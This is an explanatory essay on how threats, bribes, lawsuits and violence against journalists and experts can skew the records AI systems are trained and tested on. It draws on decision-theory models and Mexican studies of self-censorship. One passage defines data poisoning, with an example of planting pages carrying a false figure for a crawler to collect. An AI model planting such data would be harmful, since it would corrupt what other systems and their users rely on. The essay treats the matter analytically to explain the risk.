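# How threats, money and coercion aimed at journalists, fact-checkers and experts affect the information AI systems learn from

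## What ground truth means for an AI system, and what counts as pressure on it

In machine learning, ground truth is the record that developers treat as correct when they train or test a system. For questions about the world, developers collect much of that record from what reporters, fact-checkers, encyclopedia editors, scientists and statistical agencies publish. Some of these people work under threat or depend on someone with a financial stake in what they publish. If that pressure changes what they publish, an AI system may learn the changed version, and the test of its accuracy may contain the same change. Researchers have measured some parts of this process well and have only inferred others.

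Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it came to mean measurements taken at ground level rather than from a distance. In machine learning, the meaning loosened to information that developers assume to be true. For example, the labels in a well-known dataset of mushrooms came from an Audubon Society field guide, and every mushroom of unknown edibility was classed as poisonous. This was a sensible precaution for people deciding what to eat, but the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were of unknown edibility. Researchers have since treated the "poisonous" label as ground truth, even though it covers both mushrooms known to be poisonous and those whose edibility was unknown.

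Ground truth in this sense is a human record standing in for the facts. *DeepFact* (2026) gives a precise form of the idea. Each claim i has a true label, which nobody observes directly, and a human label hᵢ. A test compares the system's answer aᵢ with the human label and reports the share of matches:

Score = (1/N) × Σ 1[aᵢ = hᵢ]

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of claims. The formula does not include the true label. If the answer key to a 100-question test has five mistakes, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95, while a system that gives the key's five wrong answers and is right about everything else scores 100.

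### How a news report gets into an AI system

Suppose a tank bursts at a paper mill, and the regional newspaper reports that eleven workers went to hospital. Hospital records also show eleven, so the report is right.

The figure can enter an AI system as training text. A large language model (LLM) learns to predict and produce text from a very large collection of it, called the training corpus. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, saves the newspaper's page. Developers filter out duplicates and unwanted material, and training adjusts the model to predict what is left. Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as foundational for most LLMs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, the company's own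 crawler and non-public material such as partners' archives, and puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources. Neither summary names any news outlets, so the newspaper could not tell from them whether its report was included.

It may well not have. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, notes that many publishers began blocking the archive's crawler in late 2023, after which the collection may underrepresent them. A single page among trillions of tokens may also have little effect on a model, though a figure that dozens of other sites repeat is more likely to have one.

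A chatbot with web search can answer questions about the report without having trained on it. When someone asks how many workers were hurt, the system runs a search and composes an answer from the pages it finds. A large share of its accuracy on recent events comes from this step. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 five-option questions about same-day BBC reporting. When they switched search off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%; guessing would give 20%. Weekly use of chatbots for news is also growing, reaching 10% across 48 markets, up from 7%, according to the University of Oxford's summary of its 2026 Digital News Report.

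Search does not always lead to a newspaper. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) ran 11,000 queries through several systems and found that each cited Wikipedia more than any other site. The OpenAI model tested with search drew 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works and only 7.2% from news media. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise found few news outlets among the 25 sites that AI search engines cited most. The figures in *Answer Bubbles* probably understate how often systems cite news about a recent accident, because the queries came from a 2019 collection of Google searches. Still, news will often reach these systems second-hand. If the mill accident has a Wikipedia article, its editors may well have taken the figure from the newspaper.

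Finally, the report can become a label or an answer. For example, someone who writes test questions reads it and adds one asking how many workers went to hospital after the tank burst, with "eleven" as the correct answer. The BBC articles that Suzgun and colleagues used served both as pages the chatbots could look up and as the standard for scoring them. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes in more detail how people build such an answer key. Haas, Yona and colleagues began with 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI had released, each with at least two web addresses supplied by different people. They cut the set to 1,000, partly by removing questions whose sources pointed to different answers. Established encyclopedias were prominent among the remaining sources.

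*CommunityFact* (2026) takes its true-or-false labels from Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X write for one another's posts. Under its instructions, reviewers confirm that each label agrees with the note and do not use outside knowledge to override the note, so an error in the note would pass review.

### Harassment, financial stakes and coercion

Högberg and colleagues observe that expert labellers disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. They object to developers' tendency to think of these experts as oracles, who are always right, or as sensors, which record things neutrally. Experts also differ from sensors because other people can put pressure on them through their jobs, home addresses and bank accounts.

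Pressure is a deliberate attempt to change what a source publishes by altering what the source stands to lose or gain. A source here is any person or organisation whose published work others rely on for facts. Telling a reporter "Print that figure and you will regret it" is pressure, because it gives a reason about the reporter's future that has the same force whether the figure is right or wrong. Telling the reporter "Your figure is wrong, and here is the hospital's list" is not, because it gives a reason about the accident itself.

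Harassment is abuse, threats, stalking or the exposure of private details, aimed at a source because of its work, as when strangers post the reporter's home address under the mill story. A financial stake is money that someone gains or loses depending on what a source publishes. For example, the mill buys a full-page advertisement every week, and its owner hints that this could stop. Coercion forces a source to comply through violence, law, dismissal or control of its employer, as when a prosecutor threatens to charge the reporter unless the story comes down. These can overlap. The threats to the journalist Emanuel Fabian over bets that depended on his reporting were harassment driven by a financial stake.

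Surveys of journalists use different categories. *Journalists under pressure*, Clark and Grech's 2017 study for the Council of Europe, uses "unwarranted interference" for everything from physical attacks to cyberbullying. According to the Council of Europe, 50% of respondents reported intimidation by interest groups, 46% threats of force and 35% intimidation by the police. These categories mix who did it with what they did, so the percentages do not convert neatly into shares for harassment and coercion.

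### Other ways for the record to go wrong

Suppose the newspaper had printed "four" because the reporter misheard the hospital. That would be an honest error. Haas and colleagues found many such errors in the official answers to the original OpenAI test. If the reporter instead had friends in the mill's management and believed their estimate over the hospital's, the mistake would come from the source's own bias, without any threat or payment. Labellers have biases too. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, cites evidence that they flag hate speech more readily when it targets their own racial group.

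People can mass-produce falsehoods without any honest source. In *I'm betting this 'betting thing' is a new problem for journalism*, Yates warns of entirely fabricated news sites built to sway prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome of events. The owner of such a site could publish any casualty figure they liked.

Data poisoning is closer to pressure and easier to confuse with it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Someone who plants fifty web pages with the figure four, hoping that a crawler will collect them and a model will learn it, is poisoning data. A mill owner who pressures the newspaper never touches the data and may never have thought about AI. Planted pages may come from new or disreputable sites, which a defender can filter out, but the pressured figure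 comes from a reputable newspaper. If the newspaper decides not to run the story, there is no page for a filter to examine.

### Hard cases

A reader sends a newspaper proof that two of the eleven were visitors, not workers, and calls the reporter an idiot. The newspaper should correct the figure. The insult is not pressure, because rudeness by itself does not change what the reporter stands to lose. A threat would have been pressure, even though the demand was justified. Since threats can push a source towards the truth, whether someone applied pressure is a separate question from whether the record got worse. Pressure matters for AI data only when both happened.

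A lawsuit over a false story is a similar case. It is coercion under the definition because it uses the law to force the newspaper to act, yet the record improves if the paper retracts. But the mill's owner can also sue over a true story. If the newspaper can win cheaply by proving the eleven admissions, it has little reason to fear a lawsuit over an accurate report. If a defence would cost more than the paper earns in a year, the owner can suppress a true report as easily as a false one. Papers that haven't been sued may then avoid covering the mill too. This is a chilling effect, in which fear of punishment reduces lawful, accurate publication.

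An editor who drops a story about an advertiser because it rests on one anonymous caller is exercising ordinary editorial judgment. Dropping it is a response to pressure if the editor would have run an equally thin story about a firm that buys no advertising. The reporter cannot always tell which reason applied, and that limits what surveys can show. According to SEENPM's *CoE report*, a summary by a media network in south-east Europe, nearly a quarter of respondents in the Council of Europe study had felt compelled to hold back information, and 15% to drop a story completely. Some of those stories may have been dropped because they were poorly sourced.

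The persistent critic is harder to classify. Someone who emails every week to dispute the figure is still offering a reason about the facts, perhaps a bad one, and the reporter can easily ignore it. Five hundred people who send the same email overnight take up a newsroom's whole morning, and that may be what they want. Criticism meant to wear the reporter down is harassment. But that purpose is hard to prove, and any study that simply counts hostile messages will misclassify some ordinary critics as harassers.

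### The argument in five steps

The case that pressure on sources corrupts AI systems' facts needs five premises:

1. Pressure reaches the sources on whose work AI systems depend.
2. It changes what those sources publish.
3. The changes lean in one direction, and several sources share them.
4. The changed record enters AI systems as training text, as documents they look up, or as labels and answer keys.
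5. The usual checks do not remove the error.

| Premise | Evidence it would need | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure reaches sources | Counts of threats, lawsuits and withdrawn money from a representative sample of sources that AI systems use | Pressure is rare, or falls mostly on sources that AI systems hardly use |
| It changes what they publish | Comparisons of the same source before and after, or of pressured sources with similar unpressured ones | No difference, or fuller coverage after the pressure |
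| The changes lean one way and sources share them | Several outlets' reports set against a separate record, such as hospital admissions | Errors scatter in both directions, or enough unpressured outlets keep the fact in print |
| The changed record enters AI systems | Altered pages in a corpus, a chatbot's citations or an answer key, with a matching change in models' answers or test scores | The altered pages are absent, or models follow an unaltered source |
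| Checks miss the error | Trials of filters, cross-checking and expert review on records with a known error | A check in ordinary use catches most such errors |

On the first premise, the Council of Europe survey shows that pressure happens but not how common it is. Its respondents were mainly members of five journalists' and free-expression organisations, and people who had experienced pressure may have been more likely to answer.

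The third premise matters more than it seems to, because the fifth depends on it. Haas and colleagues discarded questions on which sources disagreed. That procedure would catch the discrepancy if one newspaper printed "four" and ten others printed "eleven". But if every paper in the region relies on the mill's advertising, they may all print "four", and the question would go into the test with the wrong answer.

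Outsiders can check the fourth premise only where developers open their training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched a public training corpus for pages from state media by matching web domains. This kind of search shows that the pages are in the corpus, but not what a model learned from them. Outsiders can't search the training data of the largest commercial models this way. EU law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which an Irish project, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, grades. It gives OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. The small French developer Pleias got an A+ on both, so fuller disclosure is at least possible.

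The premises also have to hold for the same facts. If reporters in one country face threats and a training corpus contains newspapers from another, it does not follow that an AI system's answers about either country are distorted.

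## How pressure changes a published record: silence, softer wording, false statements and withdrawal

A newspaper that gives in to pressure over the mill accident can print nothing, or print something true but vaguer or milder than what its reporter knows. It can also print a false statement, or run the story and withdraw it later. A later reader, such as a historian or a developer assembling a training corpus, would notice some of these changes far more easily than others. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to notice.

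| Change | What the newspaper does | What a later reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Takes the story down after a week | A dead link, an archived copy, or other sites that quote the missing page |
| False statement | Prints "four" instead of "eleven" | A conflict with hospital records or with another newspaper |
| Softer wording | Prints "several people needed treatment after an incident" | No error in the text; only a fuller account elsewhere shows what is missing |
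| Silence | Never runs the story | No page to examine |

The order is only rough, because if the newspaper withdraws the story before anyone copies it, a later reader sees the same thing as if it had never run.

For *Silencing Mexico* (2014), Relly and González de Bustamante interviewed 39 journalists in Mexico's northern border states in late 2011, after several years of killings of reporters there. After the murder of two colleagues, the co-owner of one outlet said, "We just stopped publishing anything to do with crime." Another newsroom stopped investigating organised crime and printed only official press releases about it. Hotel and restaurant owners pressed editors to play down mass killings.

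In one case that fits none of the four categories, a newsroom reported the discovery of several decapitated bodies but left out the message a criminal group had displayed with them. The next day someone threw a severed head with the same message near the building's security guard, and the newsroom printed the message. A fact-checker comparing the printed text with the original would find no error, even though the group had decided what the newsroom published.

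### The theory of the chilling effect

The standard account of why people hold back lawful speech comes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. His *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) treated the chilling effect as a form of deterrence, in which people stay silent because they fear a fine, prison, a damages award or the loss of a government benefit. Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) sets out the reasoning in detail. Some deterrence is benign, as when a newspaper drops an invented story for fear of a libel suit. Schauer called it "invidious" when it stops speech that the law protects.

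Schauer argues that people fear punishment even for lawful speech because the legal system makes mistakes. A speaker who knows that a statement is lawful must still consider that a court might decide otherwise, especially if the law is vague, and a defence costs money even when it succeeds. Careful speakers therefore avoid some lawful statements too. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 libel case. It said that if critics of officials had to guarantee every fact, they would hold back true statements that they doubted they could prove, and would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

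This theory concerns the law, but its reasoning can apply to other threats. In an interview introduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), Penney includes threats to privacy and threats of violence among the causes of self-censorship.

Penney's deeper objection is that the standard theory has weak empirical support and explains only why people say less. Frightened people also say different things, moving towards what they think others will accept. According to the abstract carried by LexBlog, Helen Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025) similarly argues that people who fear punishment often express themselves less, or differently. This matters for a training corpus because a newspaper that conforms, unlike one that falls silent, still adds text, which may be misleading even if no sentence in it is false.

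Proving that fear caused a silence is difficult, and US courts have struggled with it. *Chill*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that the Supreme Court has never settled on a test. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers and journalists said they had avoided certain conversations because the government might be listening. The Court ruled that they could not sue because they had not shown that the government was likely to intercept their calls. In *Meese v. Keene*, it let a film exhibitor sue because he had shown that the official label "political propaganda" would damage his reputation and his chances of re-election.

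### A rule for when a source gives in

Schauer called chilling-effect theory a branch of decision theory, and a simple rule captures the decision. Let V be what publishing is worth to the source, counting revenue, reputation and a sense of duty. Let p be the chance that someone carries out a threat, L what the source would then lose, and m the payment on offer for silence. The source publishes if

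V > p × L + m

Suppose a story about a mill is worth $10,000 to a newspaper, and the mill's lawyers threaten to sue. The editor is sure of winning, but a defence would cost $60,000, and the editor puts the chance of a lawsuit at 10%. The expected loss is $6,000, less than the story is worth, so the story runs. Now suppose the mill also offers a $5,000 advertising contract if the story does not appear. The expected cost of publishing rises to $11,000 and the editor drops the story, though neither the threat nor the contract would have been enough alone.

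The chance p is the editor's own estimate, so a lawsuit against a newspaper in the next town can raise it even if nobody has threatened the editor.

With a small extension, the rule also covers softer wording. If the chance of a lawsuit is 20%, the full story carries an expected loss of $12,000 and leaves the newspaper $2,000 worse off than silence. A vague version might be worth only $4,000 but carry a 2% chance of a lawsuit, for an expected loss of $1,200. That leaves the newspaper $2,800 better off than silence, so the editor prints the vague version. If the $5,000 contract is also on offer and requires complete silence, silence pays more again.

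Withdrawal takes less pressure than the other changes. A year after publication, the story has had nearly all the readers it will ever have. If keeping it online is worth $500, the editor will take it down over a 1% chance of the same lawsuit, which has an expected cost of $600. A threat too weak to stop a story from running can therefore still get it removed from the newspaper's website, where crawlers and search systems would find it. Getting the newspaper to print a false figure probably takes more pressure than getting it to print nothing, because the editor also risks someone producing the hospital's list.

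The rule can help predict which way a change in the threat or the payment would push a decision, even though real editors do not put a dollar value on their duties. A reporter who would sooner resign than drop a true story has a V higher than any ordinary payment.

### Threats and bribes together

The mill's owner used both a threat and a payment. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) analyses the general reason for combining them, in the case of public officials. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead?", refers to the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials between a bribe and a bullet. The paper's model covers lawsuits and smear campaigns as well as violence.

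In the model, an official controls something that a pressure group wants. Granting the favour costs the official an amount c, which may be guilt, the trouble of keeping it secret or the risk of detection. The group offers a bribe b and threatens a punishment t. The official gives in if

b ≥ c − t

This is the newspaper's rule with c in place of V, b in place of m, and t in place of p × L, because the official is certain the group will carry out its threat. Each extra unit of punishment lets the group cut the bribe by one unit.

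The group pays the bribe only if the official accepts, and bears the cost of punishment only if the official refuses. Suppose that c is 10, that 80% of officials can accept a deal, and that delivering a bribe or punishment of size x costs the group x². With bribes alone, the group must pay 10, at a cost of 100, so the favour must be worth at least 100. The cheapest combination is a bribe of 2 and a threatened punishment of 8. Its average cost is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16, which a favour worth 20 covers because the group receives it 80% of the time.

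These numbers are invented, but Dal Bó and colleagues prove that the pattern holds generally in their model. When threats are available, bribes are smaller and more groups find it worthwhile to apply pressure, so small bribes are poor evidence that there is little pressure. The model also implies that threats discourage able people from taking office, because officials end up worse off whether they accept a bribe or refuse it. If threats also discourage able people from becoming journalists, pressure could weaken coverage even of stories that nobody tried to stop.

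People who make threats may rarely need to carry them out, because many of their targets give in first. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Dal Bó and colleagues report that two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

Making people harder to bribe can shift the pressure towards violence. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) found that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public contracts and also faced more criminal violence. A newspaper that stops depending on one large advertiser might likewise receive more threats, though the study did not look at newspapers.

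### Why many independent outlets are harder to silence

The mill example has so far involved only one newspaper. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models a politician who wants to keep bad news from voters and can pay each of several outlets to suppress it. The payment might be cash or a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. In this model, outlets can hide news but cannot invent it, and one honest report is enough to inform every voter.

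Suppose four outlets have a story that a politician wants to suppress, and its audience is worth $100,000 in total. Each outlet earns $25,000 if all four publish, but an outlet that publishes alone earns the full $100,000. To keep all four silent, the politician must therefore pay each one $100,000. If staying in office is worth $450,000 to the politician, it makes sense to buy the silence of four outlets for $400,000, but not five for $500,000.

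In general, with n outlets, an audience worth a, and a benefit r from staying in office, the politician can afford to silence them all if

n × τ × a ≤ r

Here τ is the politician's cost of delivering one dollar of benefit to an outlet. If legal risks raise τ from 1 to 1.5, the politician in the example can afford only three outlets. Besley and Prat expect τ to be low for most state-owned media and for outlets whose owners have other businesses that a government can favour, and highest for private media with many shareholders.

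In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation. Silencing an easy story costs too much because every newsroom can find it, but the politician may be able to afford to silence the few well-staffed newsrooms that can find a difficult one. This makes the best investigative outlets the ones worth paying, and the stories most likely to go unpublished are those that no other outlet could have found.

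The protection that comes from having many outlets depends on each one deciding separately what to publish. One news manager told Relly and González de Bustamante that most outlets in Tijuana had agreed to drop crime coverage for more than a week while the city hosted an event meant to improve its image. Having many outlets also probably helps less against violence than against bribes, because a politician has to bribe each newsroom separately, while a single murder can frighten all of them. But newsrooms can also reduce the danger by acting together. Some in northern Mexico published the same news simultaneously, or gave outlets in Mexico City or the United States stories that were too dangerous for them to print.

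### What a reader can infer from silence

Besley and Prat point out that a country without political scandals may have very independent media or very obedient media. Politicians may be behaving well because they expect reporters to expose them, or the media may not be printing the scandals. A reader who sees only the newspapers has trouble telling which is true.

Some invented figures show how large the resulting mistake can be. Suppose a mill has a 30% chance of a serious accident each month, and newspapers report 80% of accidents and never report one that did not happen. Over 1,000 such months there will be 300 accidents, of which newspapers report 240 and miss 60. The other 700 months have no accident and no report, so the chance of an accident in a month without a report is 60/760, or 7.9%.

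Now suppose that mill owners use threats and payments to stop 40% of the reports that newspapers would otherwise have printed. The share of accidents that reach print falls from 80% to 48%. Newspapers report 144 accidents and leave out 156, so there are 856 silent months. The chance that a silent month had an accident is now 156/856, or 18.2%. A learner who does not know about the pressure will still calculate 7.9%, less than half the right figure.

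The same calculation as a formula, with s for the share of true events that newspapers report, is

P(event | silence) = 0.3 × (1 − s) / (0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.7)

The learner wrongly uses 0.8 for s instead of 0.48. Every report the learner reads is true, so checking those reports more carefully would not help. This is selective omission, in which reports are missing because of what they would have contained. If a fire had destroyed 40% of the newspapers at random, the learner would see the gaps in the archive and would not take a missing issue as evidence of a quiet month. Pressure removes the story but leaves the issue in the archive, so the learner sees no gap.

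Consulting a second newspaper can make the problem worse. If two newspapers each independently report 80% of accidents, both will miss only 4% of them, and a learner who finds no report in either will put the chance of an accident at 1.7%. But if the mill owners silence both newspapers together for 40% of accidents, neither paper reports 42.4% of accidents, and the learner should put the chance at 15.4%. The learner's estimate is now too low by a factor of nine, compared with a little over two with one newspaper, because the learner has counted one act of suppression as two independent pieces of evidence.

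A learner who knew how much reporting the pressure had prevented could correct for it. Finding that out would require a separate record that the mill owners had not influenced, such as hospital admissions. These figures also assume an ideal reasoner, and language models may not draw conclusions from missing reports in this way.

### When threats backfire

Threats do not always reduce publication. Relly and González de Bustamante spoke to an editor at a Tijuana outlet where criminals had put a price on the lives of three journalists. The editor said that if callers told the outlet not to publish something, "we're going to publish it twice over" and report the call as well. The outlet also refused government advertising, so officials could not threaten to withdraw it.

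The decision rule as it stands cannot explain this, because it treats the value of publishing as fixed. A threat can raise that value. It may be a story in itself, and it suggests that the original fact matters to somebody. It may also make the journalists more determined. If g is the value that the threat adds, the source publishes if

V + g > p × L + m

A threat therefore makes publication more likely when g, the value it adds to the story, is greater than p × L, the expected loss it adds. Suppose the mill accident was so minor that running the story would leave the newspaper $500 worse off, because it would displace a better one. The mill's lawyers then send a threatening letter, which adds $3,000 to the story's value and $1,000 in expected losses. Publishing would now leave the newspaper $1,500 better off, so the editor runs a story that would not have appeared without the letter.

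Defiance is most likely when the source can show who made the threat and has some protection against it. Dal Bó and colleagues note that a legal or media attack can backfire by suggesting that its target is honest, but that it remains effective if the public does not know who is responsible. An anonymous threat in a place where murders of journalists go unpunished adds little to g and much to p × L. Besley and Prat's model gives another reason to expect some defiance, since each outlet that falls silent leaves a larger audience for the rest.

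Defiance was uncommon among the Mexican journalists. Only two long-established news organisations in the study kept investigating regardless of the level of violence, and both had lost journalists. The researchers chose their interviewees rather than sampling at random, so this does not show how common defiance is elsewhere.

Even if editors often defied the pressure, the record might remain incomplete. In the example of the mills, pressure kept 96 accidents out of the newspapers and left 144 in. If angry editors covered ten of those 144 twice, the archive would contain 154 reports but still cover only 144 accidents.

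## Whether threats, violence and lawsuits change what journalists publish

Editors can admit in surveys that they dropped stories under pressure, but their answers do not show how much news went unpublished or what it contained. To measure that, researchers need a separate record of events, such as coroners' files, or a comparison with outlets that did not face the same pressure. Several teams have done this in Mexico, where criminals and officials often attack journalists. They found that violence changes what outlets publish, although some of the figures are less reliable than they appear. Online abuse and lawsuits are more common than murder, but their effect on coverage is harder to measure.

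### What journalists and experts say about self-censorship

The Worlds of Journalism Study's *WJS 3 core questionnaire* (2022) illustrates the limits of asking journalists directly. Respondents answer yes or no to each of a list of measures they may have taken to protect themselves in the past five years, including safety training, a change of beat and self-censorship. A reporter who once left out a name and one who gave up covering crime would both answer yes to self-censorship. Others who censor themselves might answer no because they are ashamed of it, or because they avoid certain subjects out of habit and no longer notice.

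UNESCO's *World Trends in Freedom of Expression and Media Development* (2025), a global review by the UN's education, science and culture agency, reports that media self-censorship grew by 63% between 2012 and 2024. This widely repeated figure comes from expert ratings, not from journalists or a count of articles. The statistician Aldo Magoga based it on data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions, including their media. The experts choose among a few ordered descriptions, and a statistical model, described in V-Dem's *Methodology v16*, turns their choices into scores.

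A percentage rise in such a score is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale puts its zero, and a score for self-censorship has no natural zero. A temperature rise from 10°C to 20°C, for example, is a 100% increase in Celsius but only a 36% increase in Fahrenheit (from 50 to 68). The 63% therefore does not mean that journalists withheld 63% more stories, but it does suggest that people who follow the media in many countries think self-censorship has become considerably worse. Some of them may have based that view on news of attacks on journalists, so their ratings are not independent evidence that the attacks changed coverage.

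UNESCO later gave a figure of 69% for 2012 to the end of 2025, in a statement that the Thai news site Prachatai English republished. This appears to extend the same series by one year. If so, the score rose by about 4% in 2025, though a new release of V-Dem's data may also revise the scores for earlier years.

Other organisations have also changed the number's meaning when repeating it. Jordan News' *Global Journalism in 2026* (2026) reported that self-censorship had reached 63% "among media professionals", which presents the rise in a score as a share of journalists. The United Nations attributed the increase to fear of reprisals, online harassment, legal intimidation and economic pressure. These causes are plausible, but the experts' ratings cannot show which of them, if any, produced the rise.

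### A survey that lets editors avoid confessing

For *Don't Read All About It* (Lucas, Marshall and Riaz, 2020), interviewers tried to telephone the heads of news at 1,604 local newspapers and radio stations across Mexico in autumn 2018, and 73% took part. One question was how often people connected with local organised crime asked the outlet to change or drop a story. This happened at least once a year, according to 34% of the newspapers and 23% of the radio stations.

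Editors who fear a cartel may not want to tell a stranger on the telephone about its demands, so the researchers also ran a list experiment, which lets people report something sensitive without admitting to it individually. The interviewer read out a list of experiences and asked how many the outlet had had in the past year, but not which ones. A total of 1,153 outlets answered.

About a third of the respondents, chosen at random, heard a list of three items:

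- reporting on the Mexican football team at the World Cup
- reporting on a homicide or other violent event in their municipality
- winning an award for journalism

Another third heard the same three items plus a fourth, that someone connected with local organised crime had asked the outlet to change or drop a story. For the remaining third, the fourth item was about local government instead.

An editor who answers "two" does not reveal whether the cartel's request was one of the two. Answering "four" would reveal it, but the researchers made that answer less likely by including the award, which few outlets win. Because the lists were assigned at random, both groups should on average have had the three ordinary experiences equally often. If the group with three items averages 2.10 and the group with the added cartel item averages 2.37, the difference of 0.27 must come from the cartel item,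 so about 27% of outlets received such a request.

Those two averages are invented, but 27% is the study's estimate for newspapers. It is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 48%, because only 308 newspapers answered and they were split across three groups. The estimate for pressure from local government was higher, at 46% of newspapers.

Researchers usually use list experiments because they expect people to hide things when asked directly. For newspapers, the direct question produced a higher figure than the list experiment, 34% against 27%, so there is no sign that editors were concealing requests from cartels. For radio, 23% reported requests when asked directly, but the list experiment estimated only 4%, with a confidence interval that reached only about 16%. Lucas and colleagues suggest that cartels put less pressure on radio stations because the stations carry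 less news of their own. That might explain why the radio figures are lower than the newspaper figures, but not why the two methods gave such different results for radio.

Both questions were about requests, which editors can refuse. The survey does give a hint of what editors did next, since 81% of outlets said they reported very carefully on organised crime to avoid antagonising criminals, compared with 60% who said the same about the government. "Carefully" could mean that they checked facts more thoroughly or that they left most of them out.

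### Comparing news reports with coroners' records

To find out whether coverage changed, Lucas and colleagues needed a count of violent deaths that did not depend on journalists, so they used homicide figures from coroners' reports for each Mexican municipality and year from 2000 to 2010. They compared these with a database of violent incidents between cartels, which other researchers had compiled from more than 41,000 news reports.

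Nationwide, each additional homicide was associated with 0.254 more reported incidents, or about one for every four homicides. The researchers then used a method called difference-in-differences to compare how this relationship changed in municipalities after a cartel first entered with how it changed over the same years in municipalities that no cartel entered. The method removes lasting differences between places and changes that affected the whole country, but it assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without cartel entry.

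After a cartel entered, the number of additional reports per additional homicide fell by 0.095, or 37% of the baseline of 0.254. The paper rounds this to 40% and describes it as a reduction in reporting. The percentage refers to the drop in additional reports per additional homicide, so it does not mean that two in five reports disappeared.

The same table in the paper has a second coefficient that points the other way. A cartel's presence added 2.230 reports a year regardless of the number of homicides. Putting the two together, and writing H for the number of homicides in a year, gives

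Change in reports = 2.230 − 0.095 × H

| Homicides in the municipality that year | Change in reports when a cartel is present |
|---|---|
| 0 | +2.2 |
| 5 | +1.8 |
| 23 | about 0 |
| 50 | −2.5 |
| 100 | −7.3 |

The average municipality had five homicides a year, so by these estimates a cartel's arrival increased the number of reports in a typical place. Reports fell below what they would have been without the cartel only where there were more than about 23 homicides a year. A simpler comparison in the paper's appendix gives a similar result. After a cartel entered, reports rose by about 2.6 a year and homicides by about 1.4.

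More reports do not rule out suppression. The database counts violence between cartels, and a town without cartels has none to report, so some increase is inevitable when they arrive. The flatter slope suggests that coverage then failed to keep up as homicides rose, but mass killings could explain part of that. If gunmen kill ten people at a party, the coroner records ten homicides and the database may record one incident. If cartels bring more mass killings, reports per homicide will fall even if every newspaper covers every attack. Lucas and colleagues mention multiple killings as a reason not to read too much into the size of the 0.254, and the same caution applies to the 40%.

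Another difficulty is that the study located cartels using Google News, counting a cartel as present in a municipality once enough articles mentioned the two together. If a cartel silenced every newspaper in a town, the study would class the town as free of cartels and could put it in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect of cartels too small. The measure could also inflate the 2.230, because a cartel "arrives" in the data when newspapers start writing about it, which is also when reports of its violence start to accumulate. The two alternative measures the researchers tried also came from news.

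Of the database's 105 sources, 69 were newspapers or magazines and 36 were government agencies, so the slope may be flatter partly because officials stopped announcing killings.

The paper's own checks gave mixed results. For each year from 2001 to 2008, the slope fell in the municipalities that cartels first entered that year, though the estimate for 2003 was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It did not clearly fall in those they first entered in 2009 or 2010. In one version of the analysis, the slope had already begun to flatten in the two years before a cartel arrived. Lucas and colleagues attribute this to an unusual comparison group. It could also mean that cartels were active, and newspapers already quiet about them, before the articles that revealed their presence appeared.

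When the researchers measured proportional changes instead, a 1% rise in homicides went with a 0.303% rise in reports, and a cartel's presence reduced that by 0.047 percentage points, or about 16%. Reports of cartel violence probably did fall behind the killings in very violent places, but the size of the gap depends on the measure, so 40% is not a dependable estimate of it.

### What happens after someone murders a journalist

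Jurado and Morales (2026), in *How violence against journalists reshapes the profession*, started from known attacks, so they did not have to locate cartels. They studied the killings of 45 Mexican journalists between 2010 and 2020 and counted the Twitter posts by the victims' outlets before and after. They compared these outlets with ones that had not yet lost a journalist. Earlier research had found that an outlet's Twitter posts track its activity in traditional media.

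In the ten months after a killing, the affected outlets published about 240 fewer posts a month, a 28% fall from an average of roughly 850. The effect faded between 10 and 20 months after the killing.

The number of posts fell on all topics, and the remaining posts contained more grammatical errors. This looks more like a newsroom struggling after the loss of a colleague than one censoring itself, because an outlet afraid of a cartel should cut its crime coverage but keep covering subjects like football and the weather. Some staff may have stopped work out of grief or fear, and others may have been covering for them. Self-censorship may well have happened at the same time, especially in stories about whoever was responsible, but a crime story that left out a name would not be visible in a count of posts by topic.

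Selective omission skews the archive that others later learn from, while a fall in coverage across all topics makes it smaller without necessarily skewing it. Jurado and Morales provide strong evidence that murder reduces output, but weaker evidence that it skews what remains.

Their comparison may also understate the total effect, because the researchers had no group of outlets that were unaware of the killings, and the comparison outlets may have become more cautious too. Google searches for *periodista*, Spanish for "journalist", jumped in the days after each murder, which shows that the public noticed.

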